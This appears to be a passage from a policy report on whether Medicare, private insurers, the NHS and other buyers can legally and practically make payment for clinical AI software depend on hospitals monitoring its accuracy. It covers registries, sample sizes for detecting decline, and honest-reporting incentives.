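The strongest financial term therefore covers truthfulness and political neutrality. Under the presidential order, a vendor that breaches these principles may also have to pay the cost of removing its model. A missed diagnosis or a decline in accuracy after an update carries no equivalent penalty unless the agency's own contract provides one. M-25-22 encourages performance-based contracts, so an agency could withhold money for poor accuracy.

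The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, drafted a standard AI clause in March 2026. Most of the draft concerned control of government data, American-made systems, the uses a vendor must permit and the reporting of security incidents. In 2025, GSA arranged for agencies to get leading chatbots for $1 or less for a year. At that price, withholding payment would not pressure a vendor to comply, however well the clause was drafted.

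None of these rules binds a private hospital because it accepts Medicare patients. They apply to what the government buys for itself.

### What hospitals test, and what the NHS asks

American hospitals have started to test the software they buy, though unevenly. Paige Nong and her colleagues, writing in *Health Affairs* in 2025, analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, such as programs that estimate which patients will deteriorate. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to test locally.

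A federal analysis of the 2024 survey found higher figures, with 82% of users evaluating accuracy and 79% evaluating or monitoring models after installation. Some of the increase is probably real. But hospitals were reporting on their own work, and a quick look at a vendor's dashboard can count as an evaluation just as a careful study can. The surveys also contain little information about contracts, so nobody knows how many hospitals can withhold money when a model tests badly. Most hospitals in the 2023 survey got their models from their electronic records vendor. A hospital is unlikely to replace its records system over one weak prediction tool, so its threat to leave is not very credible.

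In England, NHS buyers use a common checklist, the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria. It covers clinical safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems, and ease of use. For clinical safety, the vendor must name a responsible clinician, keep a log of hazards and explain how it has reduced each one. A separate standard requires the NHS organisation to do its own version of this work when it installs the product and to keep that work up to date afterwards.

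This checklist is more demanding than any standard American hospitals share, and it requires both sides to write down what could go wrong. But it sets no minimum accuracy for a stroke or fracture program. It also mainly tests software before adoption, so an NHS trust that wants to pay less if the software gets worse has to negotiate that itself.

### Can a small hospital bargain?

A large hospital network can ask for a silent trial, a held-back payment and a veto over updates. A rural hospital with 25 beds may get the vendor's standard contract with a signing deadline, and it may have nobody to run the acceptance test. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in a larger system.

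Shared contract terms would give the vendor a stronger reason to fix faults. A credit of $1,250 a quarter to one hospital could not justify a $20,000 repair. If 50 hospitals had the same clause and the same fault affected them all, the vendor would lose $62,500 a quarter and would fix it. Even a hospital with little bargaining power could benefit, as long as it had the right to use the common contract.

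Purchasing groups such as Vizient already negotiate for American hospitals, and NHS bodies can buy through national framework agreements. In March 2025, the European Commission's network of public buyers published updated model clauses for AI contracts, which include duties on risk management, record-keeping and accuracy. But the clauses leave payment and acceptance terms to each buyer, and a small buyer would find those terms the hardest to win alone.

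Purchasing groups have a conflict of interest too. In the United States they earn much of their income from fees that vendors pay, usually as a percentage of sales, so a group gains little by insisting on terms that drive a popular vendor away. Shared testing would not replace local testing, so a small hospital would still need someone to run a short check of its own, perhaps on a few dozen scans. The common contract could require the vendor to pay for that check, at a price the group had already agreed on.

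## Do payers have the legal power to require AI monitoring?

CMS can attach a condition to Medicare payment only if Congress has given it the power to do so, whereas a hospital can put almost any lawful condition in a purchasing contract. CMS probably already has the power to make hospitals monitor their clinical AI, because Congress lets it set health and safety requirements for every hospital in Medicare. It has much less power to base payment on how well the software works.

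### Coverage decisions

The Social Security Administration's *Exclusions from Coverage and Medicare as Secondary Payer* bars Medicare from paying for care that is not "reasonable and necessary". CMS could decide that coronary plaque analysis meets this standard only at hospitals that check the software's measurements against later tests. It used the clause in a similar way in 2006, when it limited coverage of weight-loss surgery to certified centres. It dropped that limit in 2013 after concluding that certification was not improving patients' results.

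For a national decision like this, the law requires CMS to explain its reasoning and publish the data it considered, except proprietary data. CMS would therefore need evidence that monitoring makes the service better for patients, and little such evidence exists. The clause also works only for software that Medicare pays for separately.

Coverage with evidence development is based on another item in the list, which bars payment for federal outcomes research that is not reasonable and necessary for its purpose. CMS treats this as permission to pay for services within approved studies, and CMS could require hospitals in a study to report the software's errors by version. A permanent duty to monitor is harder to justify under this item, since a hospital that checks its own software every quarter is not obviously doing research.

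Congress has also limited how Medicare may use findings from a national institute that a 2010 law set up to compare treatments. Under a related provision, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §1320e–1*, CMS can use these findings in coverage decisions only through an open process with public comment. The law doesn't authorize CMS to deny coverage solely because of such comparisons.

### Health and safety conditions

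To count as a hospital under Medicare law, an institution must meet any requirements that the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds necessary for patients' health and safety. In November 2021 the Secretary used this power, and similar ones for other facilities, to require health workers to be vaccinated against COVID-19. Two district courts blocked the rule, but in January 2022 the Supreme Court let it take effect by a 5–4 vote in *Biden v. Missouri*.

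The majority relied heavily on past practice, noting that Medicare's conditions already covered infection control, organ transplants and which staff may use X-ray equipment. The states that sued also pointed to section 1395 of the Medicare law, which bars federal officials from controlling how medical services are provided or whom a hospital employs. The majority replied that the states' reading would make nearly every existing condition unlawful.

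A duty to monitor AI looks easier to defend than the vaccine rule. It resembles an infection control programme, in which staff record problems and correct them, and it does not force anyone to undergo a medical procedure. Justice Thomas, in dissent, thought the power covered only administrative requirements like the others in the same list, such as keeping clinical records on all patients. A log of AI tools and their errors might pass even that test. However, the decision is weaker as a precedent because the Court was ruling on an emergency request and decided only that the government was likely to win, as Justice Alito pointed out in his own dissent.

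In December 2025, CMS tried to extend this power. Its *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Condition of Participation* (2025) cited the agency's "broad statutory authority" and proposed to bar hospitals in Medicare from providing children with gender-transition treatment, which it calls "sex-rejecting procedures". The American Hospital Association, the hospitals' main trade group, took no position on the treatment but questioned the legal basis. In *AHA Submits Comments on CMS Proposed Rule on Prohibiting 'Sex-Rejecting Procedures'* (2026), it said it had reviewed the conditions back to 1965 and found none that banned or required a particular treatment for a particular diagnosis. It argued that conditions should set out the processes and structures a hospital needs for safe care. Courts never ruled on the proposal. In July, NPR's *Trump's HHS abandons threat to withhold Medicare and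 Medicaid funding* (2026) reported, from an official document, that the health department would not finalise it.

Many conditions apply only if a hospital offers a particular service, such as surgery, and CMS could write one that applies only if a hospital uses clinical AI. Under the association's distinction, a requirement to test the software and record its errors would be a process. Requiring hospitals to run AI on every suspected stroke, or to follow its recommendation, would come much closer to dictating treatment. The association cites a 1989 appeals court ruling that federal officials break section 1395 if they direct or prohibit any kind of treatment or diagnosis.

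CMS could probably also make hospitals report AI errors to the government. Its conditions already require them to report data on COVID-19, influenza and RSV, another respiratory virus. In 2024 the association objected to that requirement, calling it part of a "troubling trend" of using conditions for goals without a clear link to hospital safety. AI errors that affect patients are more directly linked to safety.

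### The nursing-home staffing rule

In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear law means and can no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading. Akin Gump's *Chevron Runs Out of Gas* (2024) explains that CMS now needs the best reading of a statute, not just a "permissible" one. The law firm expects the decision to affect rules that fill a gap in a statute without express authority. The research clause does not mention registries, whereas Congress expressly left safety requirements to the Secretary, so the research clause looks more open to legal challenge than the health and safety power.

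Even express authority may not be enough. In 2024 CMS required nursing homes to have a registered nurse on site at all times and to provide at least 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day. A lawyer quoted in JD Supra's *Top Questions Health Care Providers* expected no immediate change for long-term care after *Loper Bright*, because Congress had usually delegated the power to set conditions. In 2025, federal courts in Texas and Iowa struck down the staffing standards. According to McCarter & English's *Were All Those Nurse Staffing Seminars for Naught*, the Texas court relied on *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize an agency to decide matters of great economic or political importance.

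Congress then barred CMS from enforcing the standards until the end of September 2034. CMS repealed them in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards* (2025) and now says they do not follow from the best interpretation of the law.

The staffing rule was easier to challenge than an AI monitoring rule would be, because Congress had already set its own minimum, a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day, and CMS tripled it. Congress has set no minimum for AI monitoring. The cost of monitoring would probably also be modest for American hospitals as a whole. If 5,000 hospitals each spent a hypothetical $50,000 a year, the total would be $250 million. But CMS cited the strain on rural facilities as a reason for repealing the staffing rule, and small hospitals would raise the same objection to a fixed schedule of AI tests.

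### Fees and payment pilots

Congress based the formulas for physician and outpatient fees on resources and costs. Staff time spent monitoring AI is a resource, so CMS could in principle include it in a fee. But CMS has no clear power under these formulas to cut the fee when the software becomes less accurate. Congress passed a law for each of the earlier payment conditions on CT scanners, imaging offices, health record software and hospital harms, which suggests CMS could not easily have imposed them through ordinary fee-setting.

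CMS has more discretion over the inpatient add-on. Congress let the agency set the criteria for a new technology after public comment, and CMS itself created the requirement of substantial clinical improvement. It could propose that a manufacturer also submit results from routine use to keep the add-on in its second and third years.

Pilots give CMS the most freedom. Under a 2010 law, it can waive many Medicare payment rules to test a new payment model, and courts cannot review its choice of which models to test. It can put monitoring duties in the agreement each participant signs, though these would reach few organisations at first. Axios' *Future of Health Care* reported that more than 150 were taking part when ACCESS, a pilot for chronic conditions, began. To extend a pilot nationwide, CMS must issue a regulation, and its chief actuary must certify that the expansion would not increase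 net spending. An expansion could fail that test if its monitoring requirement prevented injuries but cost Medicare money.

### Requirements in manuals and guidance

CMS runs much of Medicare through manuals and online guidance, which it can change quickly. The Supreme Court limited its freedom to do so in *Azar v. Allina* (2019), a dispute over extra payments to hospitals that treat many low-income patients. The health department had changed how it calculated the payments without first asking for public comment. Mintz's *Azar v. Allina* (2019) reports that the hospitals won 7–1 because the change set a "substantive legal standard", and the Medicare law requires public comment on such standards.

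In HHS's non-binding *Advisory Opinion 20-05 on Implementing Allina* (2020), the department's lawyers say that if the government could not prove a violation without a guidance document, the guidance has created a new rule and is invalid unless CMS took comments first. Suppose a regulation told hospitals to monitor clinical AI, and a manual added that they must review 200 cases every quarter. The government could probably act against a hospital that did no monitoring, but not against one that reviewed 150 cases.

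The lawyers make an exception for contracts, where CMS can enforce a requirement that began as guidance if the agreement expressly names it as the signer's obligation. This makes it easier to write detailed monitoring terms for a pilot than for all hospitals. Local coverage policies are weaker. Regional contractors can deny claims under them, but the policies do not bind the department at higher levels of appeal. The lawyers consider enforcement based only on such a policy generally unsupportable.

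### A hospital that certifies monitoring it never did

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 per claim, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a manager who signs a statement without asking whether anyone did the work may be liable. Employees can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money.

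The falsehood must also be material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. The leading case, *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), concerned a teenager who died after treatment at a Massachusetts mental health clinic. Several of its staff lacked the required licences or supervision, but the clinic had billed Medicaid with codes that implied they were qualified. The Supreme Court held that a claim can be fraudulent because of what it leaves out, but that calling a rule a condition of payment does not by itself make a violation material. If the government regularly pays despite knowing about violations, that is strong evidence that the violations are not material.

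Suppose CMS paid for coronary plaque analysis only if the hospital certified each year that it had checked the software every quarter. A hospital certifies the checks without doing any, then bills for 1,000 analyses. Medicare's share at the 2026 rate is $760,400. If a court treated all of it as the government's loss, triple damages would be $2,281,200. Penalties would add more than $14 million. The hospital would argue that the loss was much smaller because its patients received their analyses. Most such cases settle for far less than the maximum, but the threat is serious. The outcome would depend largely on how CMS had treated other hospitals that skipped the checks.

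| Situation | Likely strength of the government's case |
|---|---|
| CMS refuses payment whenever it discovers that a hospital skipped the checks | Strong |
| CMS knows that many hospitals skip the checks and keeps paying them | Weak |
| The hospital did all four checks, but one was two weeks late | Very weak, because the lapse is minor |
| Monitoring is only a condition of participation, and the hospital certified nothing | Uncertain, because CMS usually asks for a correction and keeps paying |

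The rule's wording also matters, because if it required only "appropriate" monitoring, a hospital that glanced at the vendor's dashboard could claim its certification was true. CMS could put the details in guidance, but fraud cases that rest on informal guidance have faced heightened scrutiny since *Allina*, according to K&L Gates' *HHS OGC Weighs in on Sub Regulatory Guidance in Advisory Opinion* (2020). A regulation could instead let each hospital write its own testing schedule and certify that it had followed that schedule. That would suit small hospitals and still give a court something definite to check.

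### Does Congress need to act?

Sita Kottilil and Amol Navathe argued in *Health Affairs* in January 2026 that paying for AI by its results may require a customised pathway. Navathe told Penn LDI that Congress may need to give CMS new authority to consider clinical effectiveness when it covers and prices AI. He thinks coverage with evidence development may be the only current way for CMS to do this, but CMS has seldom used it because it is complex and slow. He compares AI to prescription drugs, which have a similar cost pattern, but notes that AI can change after it is sold, so a fixed price may stop matching its value.

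Others want CMS to work with the powers it has. In *Request for Information*, a submission from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, Coleman and Blase asked the health department to clarify and improve the existing rules on add-ons, codes and coverage. They aim to speed up adoption and reduce health spending, and they do not propose monitoring as a condition of payment. They want FDA to adapt its oversight to software that keeps learning after release. The American Hospital Association is more worried about CMS stretching its powers. It calls conditions of participation "blunt instruments" and warns that one administration could ban a treatment that the next one requires.

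Navathe makes a strong case that CMS needs new authority over price, because it cannot easily pay according to effectiveness under formulas that Congress based on resources and costs. But its existing health and safety power seems sufficient to require hospitals to monitor AI. A new law would still help with enforcement, because Congress could authorise a smaller penalty than expulsion from Medicare, like the 15% payment cut for old CT scanners. A law would also be harder than a regulation for the next administration to repeal.

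### Private insurers and Germany

A private insurer can require AI monitoring in its contract with a hospital without permission from Congress. The contract can also give the insurer the right to audit the records and recover payments if the hospital did not do the monitoring. The insurer can change these terms at the next renewal without taking public comments. State insurance law sets some limits, but bargaining power is probably a bigger limit, because an insurer that needs the only large hospital in a city cannot easily insist on monitoring. These contracts are usually confidential, so it is hard to know whether any insurer already has such a term.

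Private insurers also have a weaker remedy if a hospital lies about its monitoring. They can sue for breach of contract or fraud, but the federal False Claims Act does not apply to purely private coverage. It can apply to Medicare Advantage plans run by private insurers, because the money comes from the government.

German law avoids much of the American uncertainty for health apps that doctors prescribe. Section 139e of the social insurance code expressly makes a listing depend on proof of benefit, so nobody has to infer the power from a general phrase like "reasonable and necessary". But the section covers only apps for patients, not software that a hospital buys to read its scans.

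## How could payment be tied to monitoring, and what would it miss?

A hospital that finds a fault in its AI software has little to gain by reporting it. Manufacturers file almost 97% of the reports in FDA's database of device problems, according to *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026). The paper cites a study of all reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023, which found that five devices accounted for 98% of the reports and that most reports described the error only as a "malfunction". Insurers rarely pay for continuous monitoring, so many hospitals lack either the money or the motive to do it. A payer could change this by making part of its payment for an AI tool depend on monitoring.

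### The published proposals

Price suggests that CMS pay for the use of AI only if hospitals share data on its performance. Sita Kottilil and Amol Navathe's customised pathway is based instead on clinical benefit, and Navathe told Penn LDI that AI should have to meet a standard set by a regulator such as FDA or CMS. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), written for the Paragon Health Institute, proposes monitoring only certain unpredictable devices. The table also includes the earlier recommendations of Jain and colleagues and PHTI.

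| Proposal | Evidence or monitoring | Who would check | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kottilil and Navathe | Proof that the tool meaningfully improves care | FDA or CMS | Coverage and price |
| Jain and colleagues | Tests of fairness, usefulness, reliability and cost, before and after adoption | Testing laboratories and the hospital itself | The hospital's decision to use the tool |
| PHTI | Results compared with what care would have achieved without AI | Not specified | Withheld payment, and a price that changes with the evidence |
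| Coleman and Pencina | Retesting or live monitoring of riskier, unpredictable devices | A registry shared by hospitals, manufacturers and technology companies | No payment, because it is voluntary |
| Price | Performance data, and accounts of how the hospital uses the tool | CMS, presumably | Medicare funding for the use of AI |

Only Price ties payment directly to monitoring data, and he doesn't say how much money should depend on it. PHTI ties payment to results, but under both its approach and the ACCESS targets, a good average can hide a rare and serious error.

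PHTI's principles also illustrate a common objection to payers as regulators, that they care mainly about cost. PHTI wants payment for AI to be "deflationary", meaning that it reduces the total cost of care in the long run without worsening health. A program that found more early cancers but raised total spending would fail that test. *To pay or not to pay for artificial intelligence applications in radiology* points out that better diagnosis can raise spending because it leads to more tests and treatment. A payer that set its own safety standard might make it strict for expensive tools and lax for tools that save money.

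The objection is a good reason to divide the work. The payer could decide how much money depends on monitoring, while a medical society or public body sets the standard and runs the registry. Japan already does something similar by tying a hospital fee to the radiological society's guideline.

Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a rival approach, in which payers would pay physicians for the care they deliver rather than for the AI tool. Physicians would stay responsible for the care and could invest in whatever software helped them. This would remove the incentive to run a program just to collect its fee. But the payer would have no separate fee to withhold if the software got worse.

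### Which devices need monitoring?

Coleman and Pencina call a device unpredictable if it can give different outputs for the same input, for example by reading one mammogram differently on two occasions. They would leave predictable devices, and unpredictable ones that can do little harm, to FDA's existing safety processes. Devices that adapt as they take in new data would be retested periodically on the manufacturer's original test data, less often if the results stayed stable. For devices whose unpredictability is built into the programming, hospitals would use their electronic records to collect data on wrong outputs, safety events and signs of declining accuracy.

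Monitoring selectively would spare hospitals a lot of work. FDA has acknowledged that it lacks the resources to expand its own surveillance much, which is another practical reason to be selective. Stanford health law scholar Michelle Mello also advises hospitals to monitor their highest-risk tools most intensively, according to Stanford HAI.

However, a program that always gives the same output for the same input can still become less accurate when the inputs change. Price's example is sepsis-prediction software whose accuracy fell sharply in 2020 because COVID-19 had changed which patients were in hospital. A new scanner can have a similar effect on software that reads images. Coleman and Pencina's definition would apparently leave such programs out, and retesting on the manufacturer's old data would not reveal the problem anyway. The risk to patients seems a better basis for choosing devices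 than unpredictability.

### How many cases it takes to notice a decline

Suppose stroke software found 90% of clots when a hospital bought it, and the payer wants to know whether that figure has since fallen to 80%. According to *Deep learning model for pleural effusion detection via active learning and pseudo-labeling*, 80% is the minimum FDA expects of this kind of triage software. The usual approximation for the number of confirmed clots needed is:

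n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

The 1.645 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. Out of 69 clots, software that still worked properly would miss about seven, while software that now caught only 80% of them would miss about 14. If 2% of scans show a clot, it takes about 3,450 scans to collect 69.

| Share of clots found falls from 90% to | Confirmed clots needed | Scans needed | Time for one hospital with 1,000 scans a year | Time for 50 such hospitals together |
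|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 | 1,000 | 1 year | 1 week |
| 80% | 69 | 3,450 | 3½ years | 3½ weeks |
| 85% | 253 | 12,650 | Over 12 years | 3 months |

A small hospital would see about five clots a quarter, too few for a reliable quarterly accuracy figure. Fifty hospitals that pooled their results could detect a bad update within a month.

Pooling works only for faults that the hospitals share. If a new scanner at one hospital cut the software's detection rate there to 80%, the combined rate for all 50 would slip from 90% to 89.8%, a drop too small to notice. Each hospital therefore needs a local test when it installs the software or changes its equipment. Testing on stored scans with confirmed clots is faster than waiting for new patients, but a new scanner won't have any stored scans yet.

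False alarms also matter if payment depends on the result. If 1,000 hospitals each ran this test once, about 50 would fail by chance even if the software had not gotten worse.

### How much payment has to depend on it

Monitoring one tool might cost a hypothetical $60,000 a year, mostly for staff to confirm diagnoses and manage the data. That figure is plausible, since Price cites an estimate of $90,000 for a hospital to validate a single kidney program and fit it into its routine.

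If a payer pays a hospital $500,000 a year for the tool, the $60,000 cost of monitoring is 12% of the payment. The payer therefore has to make more than 12% of the payment depend on monitoring, or the hospital will save money by skipping it. A 15% cut, like the one Medicare applies to scans on old CT machines, would be enough, because it would cost the hospital $75,000.

The same rule fails at a clinic that earns $40,000 from the tool. If the whole payment depended on monitoring, the clinic would drop the tool, because monitoring would cost more than the tool brings in. If only 15% depended on it, the clinic would give up $6,000 and keep using the tool without monitoring it.

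Even the larger hospital might drop the tool if most of its payment goes to the vendor. At Medicare's rate of $950.50 for coronary plaque analysis and a hypothetical vendor fee of $900, a hospital that received $500,000 would keep about $26,600 after paying the vendor. The payer would have to raise its rate, or the vendor would have to pay for some of the monitoring.

A shared registry reduces the cost of monitoring. The American College of Radiology (ACR) runs one for imaging software, called Assess-AI. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the smallest practices pay $1,500 a year and the largest $12,500, plus $500 once to join the college's registries. If the $40,000 clinic paid the lowest fee and spent a hypothetical $3,000 a year on staff time, monitoring would cost it $4,500 a year. That is less than the $6,000 it would lose under a 15% cut, so the cut would now give it a financial reason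 to monitor.

Registries are also the best answer to the objection that small providers would lose out. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2026) told the health department that many rural and poorly resourced providers lack the capacity for ongoing monitoring. Exempting them would keep the software affordable but leave their patients with the least-checked AI. Covering the annual fee for 1,000 of the smallest practices would cost a payer only $1.5 million. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, also recommends regional networks that support small hospitals. Ten of its participants were not monitoring their AI, mostly because their projects were still at an early stage.

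Others object that payment conditions slow patients' access to useful technology. This objection applies more strongly to requiring studies before coverage than to monitoring, which starts when patients are already benefiting. But any extra cost can discourage adoption. Participants in PHTI's workshop expected providers to respond to lower rates for AI-enabled care by avoiding the technology or using it only on patients for whom it is profitable. A payer could reduce this risk by paying in full for the first year while the hospital joins a registry.

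### What the radiology registry collects

Each practice gives Assess-AI details of the scan, the AI's result, the patient's demographics and the text of the radiologist's report. Practices remove everything that identifies the patient except the date of the scan. A large language model then extracts the finding from the report, such as whether the radiologist saw bleeding in the brain. The registry compares this finding with the AI's result and shows the practice how often the two agree, alongside national figures and those of similar practices.

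Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), who all have roles at ACR, explain in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* that the registry also tracks the software version and the scanner. If agreement drops after an upgrade, staff can review the cases where the software and the radiologist disagreed to look for the cause. This monitoring is close to what a payer would need, and it adds little work for radiologists because they already write the reports.

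The main weakness is that agreement with a report is not the same as accuracy. ACR calls the extracted finding "surrogate ground truth" because a language model inferred it. The software may also have influenced the radiologist. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, a study of 650 scans, every radiologist had full access to the AI's results when writing the report.

Suppose 100 patients have bleeding in the brain and the software finds 80 of them. The radiologists confirm those 80 and catch 12 of the 20 that the software missed. Their reports contain 92 cases, of which the software found 87%. The eight patients whom both missed don't appear in the data, so software that only just meets FDA's 80% minimum appears to exceed it by seven percentage points. A registry could correct for this by checking a sample of patients against their later diagnoses, or by having a second radiologist read some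 scans without seeing the AI's result.

The registry also covers few of the tools that Medicare pays for separately. ACR (2026) lists 12 uses, including bleeding in the brain, blocked arteries in stroke, collapsed lungs and broken necks. The list does not include coronary blood flow or diabetic eye disease, which accounted for most AI claims in the insurance data up to 2023. A payer could therefore most easily make payment conditional on monitoring for tools that this registry does not yet monitor.

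Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that only four health systems were fully connected to the program, with dozens more signing contracts or setting up. The college's recognition scheme, in which practices attest that they manage AI properly, had 22 health systems with 965 facilities, which suggests that attesting to good practice is easier than providing data.

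### Who would report honestly?

Monitoring creates a written record of the software's mistakes, and an injured patient's lawyer may ask for it. Stanford Law School's *Navigating AI's Role in Medicine* (2024) describes cases in which patients sue hospitals for negligence, physicians for relying on a wrong prediction, and developers for a defective product. *Anticipated AI Discovery Issues* (2026), a set of slides from the law firm Marshall Dennehey on preparing for such cases, covers requests for analyses of what went wrong and for plans to correct it. The slides include the warning "Don't create a paper trail of non-privileged emails/texts!" A hospital that follows this advice will be reluctant to discuss a suspected fault with the vendor in writing.

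Federal law protects some of these records. If a hospital collects and analyses data to report it to a patient safety organisation, the data is confidential and the other side in a lawsuit can't demand it, as MedCity News explains. But a court may reject a hospital's claim to this protection, as happened in one case MedCity News describes. In Illinois, a trial court ordered a hospital to hand over records about a patient who died after prolonged low blood sugar. AMA's *Hospital incident reports at risk of discovery in Illinois* warned that hospitals would report less if the order stood. An appeals court reversed the order in 2018.

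Making monitoring a condition of payment might weaken the legal protection for monitoring data. The law protects data that a hospital collects for the safety organisation, and a court could decide that the hospital collected its monitoring data to get paid instead. Congress could prevent this by expressly protecting the data, while still letting patients use their own medical records in court.

Not monitoring also has legal risks. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* notes that hospitals owe patients a duty to keep equipment safe and working, and applies this duty to AI. Coombs and colleagues argue that thorough records help show a hospital took reasonable care. This is probably true if the hospital fixed a fault within a week of finding it, but records would badly hurt a hospital that kept using the software for six months after finding one.

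Vendors also have mixed motives. Coleman and Pencina expect manufacturers to join a voluntary registry because early warnings could save them from lawsuits. They add that a legal rule that often shifts responsibility from the manufacturer to the doctor may not apply to AI whose workings the doctor can't assess. But fear of lawsuits can make companies slow to admit problems. Price cites a finding that almost a third of reports to the FDA's device database arrive late, most of those by more than six months, even though the law requires manufacturers to report.

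*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* proposes rewarding openness by giving developers a legal presumption that their product was not defective if they met eight standards before release, including public reporting of the model's performance. An injured patient could still rebut that presumption. Hospitals that monitor properly could receive similar protection.

The payment rule should not penalize hospitals for reporting errors honestly. Suppose a hospital loses $75,000 if its software misses 12 or more of 69 clots, and its staff count exactly 12. If they decide that one clot was too small to matter, the hospital keeps the money. Medicare has had trouble with this kind of measure before. According to *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI*, Medicare used to base part of hospital payment on patients' pain scores but stopped because of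 concern that this encouraged doctors to overprescribe opioids.

Paying for complete data and prompt investigation, regardless of accuracy, would be safer. The hospital with 12 misses would then be paid for reporting them and finding out why they happened. Automatic transfer to the registry would also help, because staff could not choose which scans to send. The payer could stop paying for the software if the registry confirmed a serious decline across many hospitals, a finding that no single hospital could easily manipulate.

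### Software without a separate payment

The Bipartisan Policy Center counted only 24 AI-specific applications with CPT codes in 2025. Payers have no specific fee to reduce for stroke software, sepsis predictions or AI note-taking, so Medicare would have to rely on conditions of participation.

Attaching monitoring conditions only to separately paid tools could also lead hospitals to avoid those tools. If monitoring added $60,000 to the cost of one program, a hospital might switch to a similar one that has no billing code and therefore no monitoring requirement.

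Tying payment to monitoring is even harder for consumer chatbots. Someone who asks a general chatbot about chest pain generates no insurance claim, and the company that runs the chatbot has no contract with the person's insurer. The Bipartisan Policy Center notes that health privacy law generally doesn't cover services that are sold directly to consumers and don't bill insurance. The Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about these services, but only after someone reports a problem. An insurer that buys a chatbot for its members, however, can require monitoring in the contract.

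If a tool is free, the payer has no payment for it to withhold. A doctor might check a drug dose on a free chatbot during a visit that Medicare pays for. In theory, Medicare could require doctors to use only monitored tools, but the claim would not show which tools the doctor used. The hospital could block the chatbot on its own computers, but not on the doctor's phone.

### Frequent updates

The FDA increasingly lets manufacturers agree on a plan for future changes when they first apply, so they can make those changes without applying again. Price explains that the plan must set out how the manufacturer will make each change and evaluate its effect. Improvements reach patients faster this way, but there is less time to collect data on each version.

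If the software were updated monthly, the 50 hospitals in the earlier example would see about 83 clots between versions. That is enough to detect a fall from 90% to 80%, but far too few to detect a fall to 85%. If it were updated weekly, they would see about 19 clots and could detect little except a very large fall. Assess-AI updates its reports monthly, according to the *Assess AI Report User Guide*, so a bad weekly version could be replaced before anyone saw its figures. For software that changes this often, the payer would have to rely more on tests before each release.

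Even the idea of a version is less useful for large language models. Price points out that a model's output depends on the wording of the prompt and on any documents the hospital has connected to it. Two hospitals can therefore run the same model and get different answers, so good results at one are weaker evidence of how the model will perform at the other than they would be for a program that reads scans.

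### Sectors without a dominant payer

Medicare's payment terms also affect many patients it doesn't cover. PHTI reports that health plans covering 165 million Americans have pledged to align with a payment structure like ACCESS's by 2028. Few other sectors have a payer with this much influence.

American schools are a useful test, because federal law already ties some of their funding to evidence. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 recognises four levels of evidence for a teaching programme:

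- a well-run randomised trial
- a study that compares similar groups without assigning them at random
- a correlational study that adjusts for differences between pupils
- a rationale based on research, with an effort to study the effects under way

Districts that use the federal money reserved for improving struggling schools must choose programmes that meet one of the top three levels of evidence. But this reserve is normally 7% of the main federal grant for schools with many poor pupils, or about $1.3 billion of $18 billion a year. American public schools spend more than $900 billion a year, mostly from state and local taxes, so a district can buy an untested AI tutor with other money.

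The law also concerns evidence from before the purchase. A good trial of a tutoring program can support its use for years, even if the company later replaces the underlying model. The district doesn't have to count the program's wrong answers. Schools would find errors harder to confirm than hospitals do, because a later diagnosis can reveal a missed clot, but a pupil who learns little may have been badly taught, absent or tired.

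A payment condition would therefore have much less effect in schools than in hospitals, unless the main funders adopted it together. A state that negotiated one contract for all its districts would have more influence than the federal evidence rule, because it could withhold the vendor's fee. Employers, banks and law firms mostly buy AI with their own money, so they would have to require monitoring in their own contracts.
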